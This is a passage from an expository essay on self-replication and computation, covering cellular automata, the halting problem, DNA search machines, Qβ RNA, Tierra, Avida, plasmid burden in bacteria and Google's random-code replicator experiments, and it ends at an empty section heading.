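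Any pattern reproduces under this rule, whether it is a circuit diagram or a random blot. Each pattern passes Moore's test, because the number of copies eventually exceeds any given N. It also seems to satisfy von Neumann's requirement, since a blot with one altered cell produces blots with the same alteration. But the case is trivial because the pattern contributes nothing to its own copying.

Requiring the double use of information is a more sensible test of self-reproduction than requiring universal construction. Requiring universal construction would exclude crystals and Fredkin's patterns, but also Langton's loops and, if Langton was right about natural systems, every living cell. The double-use test includes the loops, because their signals direct the building of the offspring, and still excludes Fredkin's patterns, because they contain no instructions.

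Even then, it is unclear how much of the copying the surroundings may do. Freitas and Merkle mention a program for the Commodore PET, a home computer of the late 1970s, whose only line is "1 LIST". Running it prints the program, because the machine already has a command for printing programs. This is von Neumann's problem of parts that are too large. A loop of five cells is likewise small largely because its designers made a rule for it, so counting cells alone understates what its reproduction requires.

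## Computing without copying, and computing by copying

Von Neumann's automaton can carry a computer as payload, but it can reproduce without one. It is less obvious whether, in a world where machines can carry out any computation, some of them must also be able to reproduce.

The usual standard for "any computation" is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A head moves along a tape of symbols, one cell at a time. At each step, the head's internal state and the symbol under it determine what it writes, which state it enters and which way it moves. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. It can also simulate itself from its own description, a process that begins to resemble reproduction.

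### Programs that run themselves

Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Sayama argues in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* that a circular computation in this proof has the same form as self-replication.

Suppose a machine M could decide the question for any program that receives its own description as input, and did so by running the program. Given its own description, M would have to run M on the description of M, which would have to run M on the description of M, and so on without end. Von Neumann's automaton forms the same chain, with building in place of running. It builds an automaton with a description attached, which builds another with a description attached. His controller, which attaches the description to the new machine, corresponds to the step that feeds a program its own description.

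The match depends on M working by running programs. If M had some other way of finding the answer, it could correctly report that it halts, and there would be no chain. The usual textbook proof therefore adds an artificial step, a machine that does the opposite of whatever M predicts. Turing disliked such tricks and found a proof in which the machine cannot avoid having to run itself. He imagined a machine H that goes through all programs in order, skips those that would get stuck, and writes down the first digit printed by the first good program, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. When H reaches its own description, the digit it needs is the one it is about to write, so it has to run itself up to the point where it runs itself, and it never writes another digit. But if there were a reliable method for recognising programs that get stuck, H could never get stuck, so no such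 method exists.

Sayama also suggests that a living thing embodies an attempt to solve the halting problem for itself, that this attempt can never finish, and that this is consistent with life having reproduced for so long. The suggestion adds little to the formal parallel, because a lineage lasts as long as it finds food and avoids disaster, and Turing's proof has no bearing on either.

M's copies give their owner no extra computing capacity, because they exist only as symbols on one tape and a single head does all the work, much as one processor runs every copy of a program. Each copy runs inside the one before it, in an increasingly indirect form. A constructor's offspring does add capacity, because it is a separate machine. Sayama makes a similar distinction for quines, which are programs that print their own text. A quine uses its stored description twice, as von Neumann's machine does,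 but it prints a static text and stops, whereas the machine's finished offspring starts building.

### A world that computes but cannot replicate

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) designed a cellular automaton that can run any computation but cannot sustain even a weak form of self-replication. Universal computation therefore does not guarantee self-replicators, even though quines are possible in any language that allows it.

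To compute with a cellular automaton, someone has to translate the problem into a starting pattern and translate a later pattern back into an answer. A clever enough translator could do all the computing itself, so a definition of computing has to limit the translator. An automaton is locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine inside a finite region that grows only as the machine uses more tape, and if the translation time stays within a bound that depends on how much tape is in use.

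The counterexample is a single row of cells. Each cell holds a tape symbol, and it may also hold a head and an arrow. The heads behave like the head of a universal Turing machine, with two additional rules:

- Two heads that come next to each other both halt.
- A head that leaves a cell marks it with an arrow showing which way it went. A head may enter a cell only if the cell has no arrow or its arrow points towards that head. Otherwise the head halts.

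A head's own arrows always point back towards it, so it can move freely over tape it has already visited. Another head's arrows point away from it and stop it. A single head that starts on a row without arrows meets only its own, so it is never stopped in this way and can carry out any computation. The automaton is therefore locally universal.

With several heads, no head can get past the place where its neighbour started. A head also cannot leave information on the tape for another, because no head can enter a cell that another has marked. The tape changes only where a head is working, and heads never make new heads, so a finite number of them can keep only a limited number of patterns in motion. Starting with an infinite row of regularly spaced heads does not help either, because a finite pattern placed among them can disturb only the nearest ones.

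Cotler and colleagues use a deliberately weak test for replication. Some finite pattern must pass through at least two different stages, and the number of copies passing through the same stages must grow without limit. Langton's loops and von Neumann's machine both meet this condition. The new automaton does not, so it also fails any stricter definition that includes the condition.

The result is compatible with quines. A lone head can run a quine and copy its text along the tape any number of times, but the copies are inert and there is still only one head. Cotler and colleagues compare this to a biological system that can make proteins from its DNA but cannot reproduce.

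Alvy Ray Smith proved that universal computation is enough to obtain reproduction. But Cotler and colleagues point out that in the one-dimensional system he described, the rule governing the cells already includes the copying mechanism, so his patterns do not have to construct it.

A stronger kind of universality does guarantee replication. Cotler and colleagues call an automaton globally universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same or lower dimension, with neighbouring regions standing for neighbouring cells. Such an automaton can simulate one that contains self-replicators, so the simulated replicators multiply in it too. In one dimension, this argument requires a one-dimensional self-replicator, which they obtained by modifying von Neumann's machine to stay within a strip 2,000 cells high and treating each column of the strip as a single cell with 29²⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

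Self-replication does not require global universality. Some automata that can run backwards support universal self-replicators, yet they cannot simulate an automaton that loses information as it runs. The ability to host universal self-replicators therefore lies strictly between local and global universality. The upper end of this ordering is less secure, because nobody has a complete definition of non-trivial self-replication, and Cotler and colleagues have to assume that a simulated replicator counts as a replicator. It is also hard to place particular automata in the ordering. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states, is locally universal, and Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it supports universal self-replication, but this is not known.

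The counterexample needed special rules to keep its heads apart, so it does not suggest that such worlds are common. But it means that replication needs a way to make or recruit new machinery, which computation does not supply.

### Built or copied

When a program copies itself inside a computer, the processor and operating system supply most of the machinery. The program copies its description, and its surroundings turn the description into another running program. This again raises the question of how much of the copying the surroundings may do. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes an experimental test in which part of the parent is damaged to see whether the damage appears in the offspring.

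The test needs a measure of how much information the offspring contains about the damage. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to the length of the list itself. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints one string when given another. If a short program can compute what changed in the parent when given the offspring, the offspring has inherited the change.

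Doubrovinski divides a pattern into a code and a machine, and calls it a self-reproducer if it meets four conditions:

- Its copies increase without limit, and a short program can recover the parent from any of them.
- The offspring inherits most random changes to the code, but carries almost no information about most random changes to the machine.
- A short program can work out the machine from the code.
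- Once the machine is gone, the code stops multiplying.

"Most" here means at least half of all possible changes, and fixed limits define "short" and "almost no". A change that prevents reproduction counts as not inherited. The second condition generalises von Neumann's remark about a damaged D with an undamaged description into a test. Biologists similarly distinguish the germ line, which passes changes on, from the rest of the body, which does not.

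The definition excludes a rule under which a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on. The pattern spreads but never breaks up into more separate pieces than it started with. The definition also excludes Fredkin's rule, which copies the code whether or not the machine is there. Fredkin's patterns seem to pass the weaker test that Cotler and colleagues use, since they change from tick to tick and multiply without limit.

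Damage is necessary because observation alone can't always show whether a machine was computed from the tape or copied from the parent. In two simple worlds, every object has a tape and a machine, and produces two offspring with the same tape. In the first world, the first two digits of the tape specify the offspring's machine. In the second, the offspring's machine is a copy of the parent's. An object with the tape 1011 and the machine 10 has the same descendants in both worlds, because its machine already matches the first two digits of its tape. Even a complete record of every generation would not show which world it came from. But if someone changes the parent's machine to 11, its offspring have machine 10 in the first world and 11 in the second.

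In the first world, damage to a machine affects only one generation, provided the machine can still reproduce, whereas in the second every descendant inherits the damage.

Doubrovinski also shows why a definition has to take the laws of the world into account. Suppose a rule lets an object reproduce only if its machine matches a particular 100-bit password. Only one machine in 2¹⁰⁰ can reproduce, but anyone who knows the rule can write that machine down at once, because the rule contains the password. The rarity of working machines makes the successful one look highly specialised, but it does not show how much of the reproduction the machine itself carries out.

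No one has yet proved the conjecture that von Neumann's machine meets the definition. To prove it, someone would have to choose a complete version of the design and show three things. First, the machine produces exact, working copies without limit, and no copies ever collide. Second, changes to its tape and changes to its body have the different effects that the definition requires. Third, a tape without a machine stays inert, which Doubrovinski expects to be easy to check. The first is the main difficulty, and it needs a proof because a simulation can confirm only a finite number of generations. The 1995 version would not qualify, because a machine that has reproduced once is no longer an exact copy.

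Doubrovinski says that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed and wrote the definitions and proofs in this part of the paper. The manuscript is also still missing some references. The argument about the two worlds is short enough for any reader to check, but the full definition needs more independent scrutiny.

### Does replication cost computing power?

One argument also uses description length to conclude that a system must give up nearly all of its computing power to replicate. It relies on the Busy Beaver function, Σ(n), which is the largest output that any program of at most n bits can print before halting. Σ grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, because a computable function that kept up with it would make the halting problem solvable.

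A replicator with a description of n bits needs a fixed number of them, k, for the machinery of replication. This leaves n − k bits for everything else, so its output can be at most Σ(n − k), which can be an arbitrarily small fraction of Σ(n). If each extra bit multiplied Σ by at most some fixed number C, then Σ(n) could never exceed a constant times Cⁿ. This is impossible, because Cⁿ is computable and Σ outgrows every computable function. So at some lengths, losing a single bit cuts the greatest possible output by a factor of more than a million, and the same is true for any larger factor.

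The third step is correct. Tiny differences in length can correspond to enormous differences in output. For example, 9⁹ is about 387 million, but adding one more 9 at the top gives 9 to the power of 9⁹, a number with about 370 million digits.

But the same fact makes the loss easy to repair. Any program can be made to replicate by putting a fixed piece of text in front of it. This text makes the computer print the whole program, including the text itself, and then run the original part. The original part appears only once, because the same copy is both printed and run, so the overhead is the same however long that part is. If the overhead is c bits, a replicator of n + c bits can print everything that the best n-bit program can, and its own description as well. If c were 10,000 bits, the overhead would be little more than a kilobyte. As a share of description length, the overhead shrinks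 towards zero as n grows. It looks enormous in the argument because it is measured there as a share of output.

The comparison also leaves out programs that never halt, and Σ(n) does not limit their total output. A program that prints 1 forever is only a few symbols long, but it eventually prints more than any halting program of a given length. With unlimited resources, a population of replicators that keeps going, with each member computing a little, could do the same.

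With limited resources, no machine gets near Σ(n) except for very small n. The universe does not have enough atoms to write out 9 to the power of 9⁹ as a row of marks, so a replicator loses nothing by being unable to do it. Σ also measures only the amount of output, while most owners want an answer to a particular question. The argument therefore does not imply that replication has a practical disadvantage. In practice, replication takes time, energy and materials, in amounts that depend on how the machine works, as with the long tapes on von Neumann's grid.

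### A search that copies itself

In all these cases copying and computing are separate activities. For some problems, however, making copies can be a way of computing. Suppose a puzzle has n yes-or-no variables, and it is easy to check whether a given set of answers solves it but hard to find one that does. A computer that tries the possibilities one at a time may need 2ⁿ checks. A machine that copies itself could instead do the following:

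1. Start with one copy, in which every variable is blank.
2. Make a second copy, and set the first variable to yes in one and no in the other.
3. Do the same to every copy for each remaining variable.
4. Have all the copies check their answers at once.

After three rounds there are eight copies, one for each way of answering three questions, and after n rounds there are 2ⁿ. Copying time grows only in proportion to n, and every copy is useful because no two carry the same answers. Cotler and colleagues report that Chou and Reggia had already used this idea on a grid, with self-replicating loops that each receive a partial solution and pass a modified version to the next generation, though the method is inefficient.

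*Computing exponentially faster* (Currin, Korovin and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of a DNA machine that computes by copying itself. In theory, it is a nondeterministic Turing machine, which may have several possible next steps. In this design, the machine copies itself so that it can take every step at once. Textbooks usually describe a nondeterministic machine as always guessing the right step, which no real machine can do. In the University of Manchester's *Scientists reveal new super-fast form of computer that ‘grows as it computes’*, team leader Ross King compares the design to a computer that reaches a fork in a maze and follows both paths.

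Each DNA molecule holds one state of the computation, as a string written in an alphabet of five symbols. Seven rules each allow one short group of symbols to replace another, in either direction. The design has fourteen chambers, one for each rule in each direction, and a vessel that mixes their products and returns them to the chambers for the next round. The chambers use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, with short pieces of DNA that nearly match the target, so that the copies contain the required change.

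Currin and colleagues tested parts of this design in the laboratory. They showed that their method could find particular pairs of symbols in a string, including one pair that occurred twice, and could swap, insert and delete symbols. They used computer modelling to check that the added pieces would not bind in the wrong places. They did not report running a complete search. They demonstrated single steps from which the machine might be built, although they say in their summary that they demonstrated the machine itself experimentally.

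These molecules do not count as self-reproducing under Doubrovinski's test, because the strands carry only code and the laboratory supplies the enzymes and equipment that copy them. They can still be used in a search, which needs only a large number of different copies.

Leonard Adleman had already used DNA in 1994 to search for a path through seven points. He made random strands that represented possible paths, then picked out a correct one. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes such methods as avoiding exponential time by using exponential amounts of DNA.

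*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) bases that description on Adleman's kind of search, but the Manchester design makes the same exchange, which a rough calculation can quantify. Currin and colleagues use three DNA bases for each symbol and three more for a spacer, so a string of n variables needs about 6n base pairs, at about 650 grams per mole each. The calculation assumes that one molecule is enough for each combination and that a round of copying takes an hour. These assumptions favour the DNA machine, since one of Currin and colleagues' swaps takes seven stages of PCR. For comparison, the calculation assumes that a supercomputer checks 10¹⁷ combinations a second, about the number of operations that Currin and colleagues' figures imply for the fastest one at the time.

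| Variables | Copies | DNA needed | Time to make the copies | Supercomputer's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 milligrams | 2.1 days | 0.01 seconds |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4 grams | 2.5 days | 12 seconds |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5 kilograms | 2.9 days | 3.3 hours |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 630 kilograms | 3.3 days | 140 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 820,000 tonnes | 4.2 days | 400,000 years |
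| 153 | 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ | nearly twice the mass of the Earth | 6.4 days | 4 × 10²¹ years |

On these assumptions, the DNA machine overtakes the supercomputer at 75 variables, when it needs about 18 kilograms of DNA. At 85 variables it needs 21 tonnes, more than a thousand times as much. Copying therefore has an advantage only over a narrow range before the amount of DNA becomes unmanageable. The range may be even narrower in practice, because chemical errors would require many molecules for each combination, and electronic computers can often rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one.

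Currin and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that the Earth has only about 10⁴⁹ atoms, which would run out at 163 variables even if each copy were a single atom. They conclude that a lack of space, not time, protects secret codes from such a machine. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 280 trillion tonnes of DNA by the same calculation. The University's announcement, by contrast, quotes King as saying that the computer's ability to grow "makes it faster than any other form of computer", but does not mention how much material the growth needs.

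Even with unlimited material, the number of processors that signals can reach in a time t grows at most as t³ in ordinary space. Kreinovich and Margenstern, in *In Some Curved Spaces, We Can Solve NP-Hard Problems in Polynomial Time*, calculate that the processors' total work therefore grows at most as t⁴. A search over n variables that needs 2ⁿ checks then takes a time that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/4). For large searches, this minimum time doubles with every four extra variables, however quickly the processors copy themselves.

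A hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance, would have enough room for 2ⁿ processors. Installing them one at a time would still take exponential time, so Kreinovich and Margenstern propose robots that build more robots around them. No user could receive 2ⁿ separate messages, so in their scheme each robot exchanges messages only with its neighbours. The results travel back through the tree of robots in stages, with each robot combining a few messages into one.

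## RNA, Tierra and Avida: what selection keeps

A designer decides what each copy does in a search that works by copying, but when copies differ by accident and compete for room, selection determines which of their abilities last. A payload lasts only if it meets the s/(1 − s) condition, by bringing in more copies than are lost by carrying it. Whether it does so depends on the environment, so the same payload can last in one and disappear in another. Experiments with RNA, computer programs and bacteria show this, because each environment favoured different traits.

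### RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a strand of RNA. Some of these genes code for its protein coat and for part of its replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman took the RNA out of the virus and asked what would happen to it if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

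They mixed the RNA with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, and let copying run for 20 minutes. Then they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and repeated this for 74 transfers. Over the series they shortened the copying time to 15 minutes, then 10, 7 and finally 5, to favour the molecules that were finished first.

Each sample was about a twelfth of the volume of the next reaction, so the RNA had to double about 3.6 times per transfer to keep up with the dilution. It doubled about 270 times over the whole experiment, which was possible only because the experimenters left most of the RNA behind at each transfer.

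After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, RNA of the original size had disappeared. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length, and the enzyme made new molecules 15 times as fast as with the original. The shorter length accounts for a factor of about six, because the enzyme had only 17 percent as much to build. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster building, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the short RNA also interacted more efficiently with the replicase. They measured these rates with enough RNA to make the enzyme the limiting resource, so the factor of 15 compares copies per unit of enzyme. The difference in r when enzyme is plentiful could be larger or smaller.

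Inside a bacterium, the virus uses the lost genes to make replicase, which copies its RNA, and a coat, which it needs to reach the next bacterium. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the replicase and moved the RNA from tube to tube themselves. The tubes also lacked the machinery for turning genes into proteins, so the genes could not have helped anyway. They brought no extra copies, but the enzyme still had to copy them. Because they took up 83 percent of the molecule's length, they would have had to make the RNA multiply nearly six times as fast to make up for the extra copying time.

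Random fragments of the RNA cannot complete the copying process, because the replicase has to recognise its template. The review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. It also describes a version of the experiment with ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders RNA copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had changed at three points and become more resistant to ethidium bromide. Selection for fast copying can therefore favour new abilities as well as shorter molecules, if the conditions make those abilities useful.

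*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that, strictly speaking, the RNA did not copy itself, because the replicase did the copying. The RNA also fails the double-use test, since nothing in the tube read it as instructions. The genes for copying could disappear because the experimenters supplied the replicase, and that supply did not shrink when the RNA lost the gene for making it.

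### Programs that borrow the copier

In Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, replicators can also use copying machinery that they do not carry, but this machinery belongs to their competitors and can run short. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, in which short programs copy themselves. Each program gets a little processor time in turn. Once the memory is about 80 percent full, the system deletes programs, mostly the oldest, although those that make many errors tend to be deleted sooner. Random changes occur in some of the copies and occasionally in programs already in memory. Programs can read and run each other's code but cannot overwrite it.

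Ray wrote the first program, which has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds its beginning and end by searching for short patterns of instructions that mark them, calculates its length, reserves memory for an offspring and runs a copying routine.

Changing a single bit can turn the mark at the start of the copying routine into the mark for the end of the program. The altered program measures its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without a copying routine. These offspring search the surrounding memory for the missing routine. If one finds an intact program within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions away, it uses that program's routine to copy itself. Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

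The parasites do no direct damage to their hosts, but they are shorter and so copy faster when processor time is shared equally. As they spread, hosts become scarce and many parasites can no longer find a copying routine. Their failed searches count as errors, so the system deletes them sooner and the hosts recover. When Ray put the 80-instruction program and the 45-instruction parasite together, their numbers rose and fell in a stable cycle. The copying routine survived because parasites could reproduce without their own only while enough other programs carried one.

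Mutation also changed the hosts and parasites. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the original parasite, which soon died out among them. A parasite of 51 instructions then overcame this resistance. Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite.

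This theft takes some extra computing. Ray's original program measures itself only once, before its first copy. That copy takes 839 instructions, and each later one takes 813. A hyper-parasite measures itself again after every copy. If each measurement takes about 26 instructions, the difference between those two figures, it adds around 3 percent to the work of copying, and in return the hyper-parasite can gain whole processors. Ray had set no reward for this computation, and it spread because it produced more copies.

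The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then took over. They could copy themselves only next to others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. This arrangement let them be shorter, which was part of its advantage. Eventually programs as short as 27 instructions got between these neighbours and intercepted control as it passed. The shortest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

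Parasites also stopped the shortest hosts from taking over completely. In one trial without mutation, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the trial with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 of the 21 kinds, including the parasite, remained after 35 million.

However, the advantage of being short depended on how Ray divided processor time. The work of copying a program is roughly proportional to its length L, so a program that receives processor time in proportion to Lᵖ grows at a rate proportional to L^(p−1). If every program gets equal time, p is 0 and a program half as long grows twice as fast. When p is 1, length makes no difference, and when p is above 1, longer programs grow faster.

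The runs broadly followed this rule. Settings that favoured short programs produced many small parasites. Settings that favoured long ones usually produced programs of several hundred instructions, and in one run more than 23,000. At the neutral setting, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then rapidly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. The longer programs did not have to compute anything useful. They also suffered more errors each time they were copied. Two populations died out after their programs had grown about tenfold while the error rate stayed the same, and Ray suspected that hardly any could still copy themselves accurately.

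### Paying programs to compute

Avida is a similar world in which the experimenters can also reward programs for particular computations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment that began with a program of 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. The memory held 3,600 programs, and once it was full, each new program replaced an old one. Running an instruction used one unit of energy, and programs received energy in proportion to their length, much as in Tierra's neutral setting.

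Programs received energy faster, and so ran faster, if they performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Each of the two easiest functions doubled the rate, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program had to compare two strings and output a 1 wherever their bits matched and a 0 wherever they differed. An output with even one wrong bit brought no reward, and a program could be rewarded for each function only once in its lifetime. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million times as much energy as a program of the same length that performed none.

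EQU easily met the s/(1 − s) condition. The shortest known program for it has 19 instructions, and the starting program used 189 units of energy to make a copy. Running the 19 instructions once would therefore add about 10 percent to the energy needed for a copy, and EQU would have to raise the growth rate by about 10 percent to offset this. EQU raised the energy supply by 3,100 percent.

The researchers ran the experiment with rewards for all nine functions, with rewards for EQU and most of the others, and with a reward for EQU alone.

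| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Removing one or two of the simpler rewards made little difference, and chance could explain the gap between the first two rows. Removing all of them stopped EQU from evolving, although the reward for EQU was unchanged. The condition predicts whether a payload will last once a replicator has it, but not whether mutation will ever produce it. The populations in the last row did not lack variation. On average, they produced about 21 million different programs, compared with 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

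The simpler functions helped because programs reused parts of them to perform EQU. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. Although a single change could destroy EQU, it lasted until the end of the experiment because programs that lost it copied themselves more slowly and died out.

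In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that first produced it would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. Most of the 23 mutations broke some simpler function, and 13 made copying less efficient. The same mutation could therefore spread in one environment and die out in another, depending only on whether the experimenters rewarded EQU.

Avida's rewards tie computing closely to copying. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that solving a task in Avida speeds up a copying instruction that the system already provides. In their own experiment, where programs arise from random code, solving a task only gives a program more opportunities to copy itself.

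### Gene circuits in bacteria

Engineers who add genes to bacteria want those genes to survive as the cells multiply, which is the opposite of what Spiegelman's group wanted. They often put the genes on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the cell copies along with its own. *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits* describes how engineers build genetic circuits from standard parts, including BioBricks, which share a common format so that they can be joined.

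Radde, Mortensen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit*, measured how much 301 BioBrick plasmids slowed the growth of *Escherichia coli*. Of these, 59 clearly slowed growth. The slowdown was reliably above 20 percent for 19 plasmids and above 30 percent for six of those, but none was reliably above 45 percent. Most of the plasmids that slowed growth did so by using up the cell's limited capacity for making proteins, although some slowed it in other ways.

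The researchers also modelled what happens when a mutation breaks the circuit and removes its whole cost. If the circuit slows growth by a fraction b, engineered cells multiply at a relative rate of 1 − b and mutants at a rate of 1. With a mutation rate of μ per cell division, mutants make up half of a population that grew from a single engineered cell after about

1 + [(1 − b)/(b·ln 2)]·ln[b/(μ(1 − b))]

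doublings. The table uses a mutation rate of one in 100,000, which Radde and colleagues consider typical for genes on a plasmid.

| Slowdown from the circuit | Doublings until half the cells are mutants |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | about 990 |
| 10% | 122 |
| 20% | 59 |
| 30% | 37 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 50% | 18 |

A single cell needs about 34 doublings to fill a test tube and 56 to fill a 1,000-litre industrial tank. The formula somewhat underestimates circuits' stability because it lets a fraction of a mutant appear at once, whereas a real population has to wait for the first whole one. The researchers' simulations account for this. In them, at the same mutation rate, mutants usually take over by the time the cells fill a test tube if the circuit slows growth by at least 50 percent. Engineers need about a test tube of cells to check that they have built the right plasmid, so they may never obtain a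 working sample of a design that slows growth this much. At larger scales, slowdowns of 20 to 30 percent can cause failure.

The team's own controls, five plasmids that produced a blue fluorescent protein, provided an unplanned test. The two with the strongest signals for making protein should have slowed growth most, but they slowed it least. When the researchers went back to frozen samples of the original cells, they found that the working stocks had mutated. The mutations had reduced the slowdown from 45.8 to 17.8 percent in one case and from 41.9 to 17.2 percent in the other. The mutated cells still glowed to some extent, so selection had reduced the payload's burden on growth without removing the payload entirely.

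The finding that no plasmid slowed growth by more than 45 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collection contains only plasmids that someone managed to grow and submit, and some may have mutated before anyone measured them. The model predicts this, but it also means that the measurements cannot show how much the original designs slowed growth. Sequencing found large deletions or other major discrepancies in seven of 215 plasmids, and the researchers could not be completely certain whether these were mutations or mistakes in the records.

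The plasmids also carry a gene for resistance to an antibiotic that the researchers added to the growth medium. Cells that lose this gene stop growing or die, so the gene remains even when mutations damage the circuit beside it. Engineers can protect a circuit in the same way by making the cell's survival depend on it. Alternatively, they can keep the circuit off while the cells multiply and turn it on once there are enough. This is the plan of copying first and computing last, and here it also gives mutants little advantage during the copying phase.

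### How much the experimenters decided

One could object that these experiments show only what their designers arranged. Spiegelman's group selected for fast copying, the Avida researchers rewarded logic, and both got what they selected for. The rewards in Avida came from outside the programs' world, as *Tapes Together Strong* also notes. Lenski and colleagues considered a narrower objection, that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions from which EQU could develop. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer about how complex functions arise, but it does not show that other environments reward computing.

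The objection is right about how often computing survives. The figure of 23 populations out of 50 depends on the rewards, the mutation rate and the length of the experiment, and doesn't apply outside Avida. In Tierra, too, Ray could make long or short programs win by changing one number. Avida's rewards were also generous. Even the easiest function doubled a program's speed, so the results are little guide to what happens when computing gives only a slight net advantage.

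The objection has less force against the claim that selection removes a payload that reduces the number of copies overall. The researchers working with bacteria wanted to keep the strongest versions of their circuits but lost them anyway. Ray did not design the parasites or their use of other programs' copying routines. The claim is simple arithmetic, and experiments can show how much it matters in practice. A circuit that slows growth by 30 percent may fail before the bacteria fill an industrial tank, whereas one that slows it by 1 percent would last for hundreds of doublings. The researchers could not confidently detect any slowdown for 242 of the 301 plasmids.

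An owner who wants replicators to keep computing, and who controls their energy, can do what the Avida researchers did and give more of it to those that produce correct answers. She would have to check the answers, as Avida checked all 32 bits, and choose carefully which results to reward. In Avida, a program gained nothing by performing EQU more than once in its life, so selection did not favour programs that repeated it.

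## Google's self-replicating Z80 programs

Tierra and Avida both started from a hand-written replicator. Researchers at Google have since built worlds of small programs that begin as random bytes, so copying has to arise by accident before selection can favour it. In two 2026 studies, they also gave the programs something to compute. Computing and copying compete for space in a short program in the first study, and for energy in the second.

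In every version of the experiment, the system picks two programs, joins them end to end, and runs the joined bytes as code for a limited number of steps. It then cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the population, with any changes made during the run. A program reproduces only if the run copies its bytes over its partner's. The number of programs never changes, so every new copy replaces another program.

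### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programs ran in BFF, a tiny language in which most bytes do nothing. The researchers set no goal and offered no reward, but in 40 percent of runs, stable replicators appeared within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. Replicators also appeared in machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor used in many home computers of the early 1980s.

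The 2024 study argued that interactions between programs are an effective way to find replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, withdraw part of this claim in *BFF*. The original study could detect a replicator only once it had taken over, when the whole population suddenly became much easier to compress. The new study tests each program directly by following nine lines of descent for five generations, with fresh random bytes as the partner each time. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive in three or more of the lines.

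With this test, the researchers could compare interaction with simply drawing new programs at random.

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
| --- | --- |
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 |

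The byte 64 helps because it can set the positions for reading and writing exactly one program apart, which makes an exact copy easier.

Drawing whole new programs changes far more bytes than interaction does, so the team also tried giving each byte a 1 in 200 chance of mutating. With the best mix of bytes, this produced a replicator after 1.9 million tests, fewer than interaction needed. With all bytes equally likely, it took 950 million, about 190 times as many as interaction needed without any tuning. Random mutation therefore beats interaction only if someone who knows the language chooses the mix.

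Replicators need interaction to spread, because a mutation changes only one program. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that built up longer pieces of copied code, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Five million tests is only about 38 per program in a population the size of the 2024 study's, a small fraction of 16,000 epochs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of BFF, but it suggests that many early replicators disappear before they can spread.

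### Room for copying and room for computing

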